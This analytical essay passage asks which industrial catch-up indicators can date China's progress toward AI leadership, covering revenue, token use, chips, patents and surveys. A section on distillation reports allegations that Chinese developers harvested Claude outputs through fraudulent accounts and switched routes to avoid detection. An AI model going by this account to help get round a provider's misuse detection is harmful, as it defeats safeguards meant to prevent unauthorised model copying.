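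Losses are even harder to interpret, because they can include large accounting charges. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but Rijo notes that $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge. Z.ai spent 2.2 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, which might suggest that investors were paying for its market share. The margin on each sale is a better test of whether a developer is selling at a loss to win customers. Z.ai's margin on cloud services rose from −0.4% to 24.6% in a year, so its recent growth didn't come from selling below the cost of running the models.

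### Users, tokens and downloads

A country's share of use and its share of revenue can differ much more in AI than in solar panels, because open-weight models are free to anyone with the computers to run them. Developers charge for cloud access by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Suppose Chinese and American models each process half of the world's tokens, and the Chinese ones cost a fifth as much. The Chinese share of revenue is then 17%. If customers run half of the Chinese tokens on their own machines and pay the developer nothing, that share falls to 9%.

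A price cut can also hide progress, because revenue falls when customers switch to a better model that costs less. 李 reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash costs about a tenth as much as GLM-5.2 and, according to the company, does several things better.

Volume measures avoid that problem, but the number of registered users is a poor guide to how many customers a developer has. Z.ai's platform had more than 7.4 million business and developer users by mid-2026, up 144% since the start of the year, according to ifeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Its daily active paying users rose by 603% by the end of August.

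The number of tokens processed rose more than 40-fold. That is a good sign that people are using the models, but token counts also grow for reasons that have little to do with customers. A model that reasons at length uses far more tokens per answer than one that answers immediately, and an agent working on a program may reread the same files dozens of times. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so a billion tokens may represent more text at one company than at another.

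Downloads are the weakest measure, because a download counts once whether someone tries the model for an afternoon or serves a million customers with it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025, but also that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American one on almost every benchmark.

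As with trains, sales at home and abroad should be measured separately. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a large Chinese share there would be weak evidence of leadership. Use in the United States is better evidence, and two parties with opposite interests agree that it is substantial. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reports that two committees of the House of Representatives are investigating Chinese models inside products that hundreds of thousands of American developers use every day. China's commerce ministry says that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models.

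Analysts can therefore use revenue to date commercial leadership, if they count actual sales over at least half a year, and they can use usage figures to date adoption. They can't use either to date technical parity, because a cheap model that is six months old may be all that a customer needs.

### Trade

Export complexity doesn't carry over to AI, because no customs office records a request sent from Jakarta to a model in Beijing. National accounts do record trade in services, but only in broad classes such as computer services, which combine AI with payroll software. They also leave out free downloads, which involve no transaction.

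Unit values have a closer equivalent in the price per token, but it is as ambiguous as the price of a Chinese television. Z.ai's average price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of August. Better models could explain the increase, but so could a chip shortage or customers switching to the more expensive models. An analyst would have to compare prices for models of equal ability, which requires the test scores anyway.

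### Domestic content: whose chips

Domestic content applies better to AI, where it has two parts: the chips that do the computing and the knowledge that comes from other models.

For chips, the obvious measure is the share of a model's computation that runs on Chinese processors. Counting the processors themselves would be less accurate, since a weak chip does less work than a strong one. Analysts should also separate training, which creates the model, from serving, which answers customers' requests. Suppose a developer uses 30% of its computation for training, all of it on American chips, and 70% for serving, of which Chinese chips do 60%. Chinese chips then do 42% of the total, although the developer could not have built the model with them.

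Serving is easier to move to Chinese chips than training because it splits into many small jobs. Training a frontier model ties thousands of processors together for weeks, so it also depends on fast connections and reliable software. Z.ai has expanded its use of Chinese chips for serving, according to 李, but gives no percentage. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia processors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained models on Nvidia's GB300 servers, possibly in Thailand.

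A Chinese chip can have foreign content too. In 2025 TechInsights found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend processors. Kee and Tang had to correct for similar foreign content when exporters' Chinese suppliers used imported materials.

No leading Chinese developer publishes these shares, so they can't yet be used to date anything. An easier milestone to check would be the first frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, the equivalent of an airliner with Chinese engines. Chinese logic chips are about five years behind, so this milestone could come well after a Chinese model first gets the top score.

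### Domestic content: distillation

In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most valuable answers include the intermediate reasoning, because the developer's model can then learn the method as well as the result. American companies mostly hide that reasoning and forbid customers from training competing models on their output.

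Anthropic made the first detailed accusation against Moonshot in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The company based this on data attached to the requests, which it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the match, but the accusation concerns specific conduct.

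The government's accusation in July was broader. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between routes to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers complained about the missing evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

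In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory describes how the companies disguised their requests, and that none of the six replied when asked for comment.

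Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, had responded to the July accusation by noting that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joking that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The company also responded that K3 rests on an original architecture, not on distillation, according to 0dev's *Moonshot AI Denies Distillation Rumors for 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Model*.

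Xia's dates are good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable. But they don't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, or the earlier use of other Claude models that Anthropic alleged in February. The argument about architecture is weaker, because a developer can design its own network and still distill another model by training on its answers.

China's government also rejected the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said that the accusation lacked evidence and claimed, without giving evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

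Moonshot probably trained on Claude's output to some extent, given how specific Anthropic's account is. But domestic content depends on how much this training helped, which is a separate question.

The volume of data is a poor guide. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the roughly 30 trillion on which Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash. Alibaba's alleged campaign was much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the company's later findings, and the American radio station WDEZ reports more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. On the same assumption, those exchanges would equal about 1% of a training set that size.

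But developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stage of training, where a small amount of data can change a model a lot. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. The company says the two models have the same architecture and size, and that more late-stage training alone raised the rate of finishing coding tasks by over 50%.

The best measure would be in time:

months gained by distillation = lag of the model trained without foreign output − lag of the model as released

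Only the developer could train both versions, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a model distilled from Claude should be weaker at hacking than at other subjects, and K3 was. Other Chinese models don't follow this pattern. The advisory also accuses Z.ai, but CAISI found its GLM-5.2 four months behind in security and six months behind overall. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Either Moonshot found another way to learn hacking or the filters were never the main obstacle.

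A second sign will be whether the lag changes as American companies block distillation. Kratsios expects the abilities of distilled models to fade as these companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers but expects that restricting it won't decide the balance. If Kratsios is right, the lag should lengthen in 2027. Export controls are also limiting the supply of chips, however, so it will be hard to tell which caused a longer lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives both pressures as reasons why the lag could grow to nine months.

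Distillation also affects what a short lag means. A student model can't learn from a teacher that doesn't exist yet, so a developer that relied entirely on distillation would always reach each level of capability after the leader. It might stay three months behind for years without getting any closer to leading.

### Patents and papers

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, while most estimates put China's lag in AI at two to ten months. By the time a patent application on a new training method is published, China may have caught up and fallen behind again twice. Companies never apply for patents on many of the most useful methods, because publishing a method would reveal it to rivals, and it's hard to prove that a rival used it inside a closed model.

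Paper counts are biased in China's favor. The leading American developers have stopped publishing most details of their best models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release technical reports along with their weights. A rising Chinese share of important AI papers could therefore reflect American secrecy. That secrecy also weakens Chen and Esposito's result for AI patents.

Published work is still good evidence of where a particular idea began. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* traces two of K3's main components to Moonshot's earlier research. One replaces much of the model's memory of a long text with a compressed version. In a 2025 experimental model, it cut memory use by up to 75% and made text generation up to six times as fast at lengths of a million tokens. The other lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas the standard design adds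 them all up with equal weight. Moonshot published both before Fable came out, so K3 is more than a copy of Fable.

The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor. This figure is less useful as evidence because it combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better "data recipes", which would include any distilled data.

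American developers have also adopted Chinese methods. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published a way to record the order of words by rotating the numbers that represent each one. Meta built it into its Llama models and OpenAI into its open-weight gpt-oss. In 2024 DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power because it grades several answers to the same question against each other instead of training a second model to judge them. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have since used it. We know about these cases because the American models are open. We don't know what OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed for their closed models, so a list of adopted Chinese methods will be too short.

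Ideas, like factories, can be hard to assign to a country. Nearly every large language model uses residual connections, the standard design that K3 modifies. Kaiming He and three colleagues introduced them in 2015 at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so the invention is Chinese by location but American by ownership.

Adoption by rivals resembles the test suggested above for medicines, which is whether former leaders begin to follow. It can show when a Chinese group first contributed something that leading developers needed, which for language models was no later than 2021. That was long before any Chinese model was close to the best, so the date shows when Chinese researchers began to invent, not when Chinese developers caught up.

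### Expert surveys

In 2022, the South Korean ministry's experts estimated Chinese AI's lag at 1.3 years, or about 16 months. That is more than twice the seven-month average that Epoch AI later found, and much closer to its longest measured lag, the 14 months behind GPT-4.

The agreement may be luck, because the survey defines its gap as the time a country needs to catch up. Four years have passed since the 2022 survey, and China is still behind. If the survey's AI gap shrank in proportion to its overall gap, it would have been about 11 months in 2024.

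A survey every two years is also too slow for AI. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis rankings between July and September 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". That fairly describes the test results, but it includes no date or number to check later. Surveys would be more useful if organisers asked experts every few months about named models and about qualities that benchmarks miss, such as how dependable a model is in ordinary work.

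### A start date for AI

Chinese AI has no technology-transfer contract to mark the start of imitation, because its researchers learned from published papers and code. The next best starting point is the first product in a line that later reached many customers. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and CAISI dates the company's first GLM models to March 2021.

March 2021 is a better main start date than the usual alternative, the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Counting from ChatGPT leaves out years of work at Z.ai, Alibaba and Baidu, just as counting wind turbines from 2005 would leave out Goldwind's first seven years. ChatGPT showed how large the demand was, so its release fits better as the opening of a window of opportunity. There is still a strong argument for the later date, since Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't exist before 2023, and November 2022 is the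 second start date. Using it shortens every duration by 20 or 21 months.

### A finish line for AI

Without a rule about breadth and persistence, an analyst could call Kimi K3 a frontier product because it took first place in July 2026 on Arena's Frontend Code leaderboard, which ranks models on building web pages (Ji and Pedone, *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*). But according to ABC News, K3 never ranked higher than third overall, and it dropped six places in about two months because American companies released better models.

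A workable finish line would have these conditions:

- Chinese developers' models hold the highest overall score on more than half of the days in a 12-month period.
- This happens on two broad indices from different organisations, at least one of which relies mainly on private questions.
- Only models that outside customers can use count, on both sides.

The date of leadership is the first day of that period. Requiring five unbroken years, as for trains, would delay any result until the end of 2031 at the earliest, and developers will probably have replaced their models many times by then. But a lead that passes the one-year test should be treated as provisional until it has lasted five years, so that the result remains comparable with the other industries.

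| Finish line | Date reached | From March 2021 | From November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (provisional) | 3 years 10 months | 2 years 1 month |
| First place on one coding leaderboard | July 2026, Kimi K3 | 5 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Highest overall score on any date | not by early December 2026 | over 5 years 8 months | over 4 years |
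| Highest overall score for most of a year | not by early December 2026 | over 5 years 8 months | over 4 years |
| Largest revenue | not by early December 2026 | over 5 years 8 months | over 4 years |

The first row is the most favorable to China and the least convincing. Chinese developers have mostly held that lead since, but the comparison covers only openly licensed models, so it leaves out the strongest competitors, who chose not to publish their weights. CRRC's market share has a similar weakness, because foreign firms couldn't enter that market.

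A fair objection to the breadth condition is that it holds AI to a stricter test than other industries. The comparison of industries accepted a turbine for its size and a flash chip for its number of layers. By that looser standard, K3's coding result would count and AI would have taken five years, less than any frontier product in that comparison. The stricter test still seems right for AI because developers sell these models as general tools, and because with dozens of leaderboards, some Chinese model was bound to come first on one of them.

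AI has not yet met the stricter test, so it counts as a censored case. Only two of the 13 industries had a frontier product within six years. Adding AI to the Kaplan–Meier estimate would not change it, because AI has been observed for less time than the fastest industry on the list took to finish. AI hasn't taken unusually long, and it is too early to tell whether it will be quick.

### Which indicators carry over

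| Indicator | Nearest AI equivalent | Does it carry over? | What it can date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product launches | release dates of models with equal scores | yes | the lag, in months |
| Market share by value | revenue from models over half a year or more | with changes | commercial leadership |
| Market share by volume | paying users, tokens and downloads | with changes | adoption |
| Export complexity | none | no | nothing |
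| Export prices | price per token at equal ability | with changes | nothing on its own |
| Domestic content of parts | share of training and serving on Chinese chips | with changes | independence from foreign chips, once developers publish figures |
| Domestic content of knowledge | months gained by distillation | with changes | nothing yet |
| Patents | AI patents | no | nothing recent enough to use |
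| Papers | published methods that rivals adopt | with changes | the origin of single ideas |
| Expert surveys | frequent ratings of named models | with changes | the direction of change between rounds |
| Start and finish rules | first GLM models; top overall score for most of a year | with changes | a minimum duration so far |
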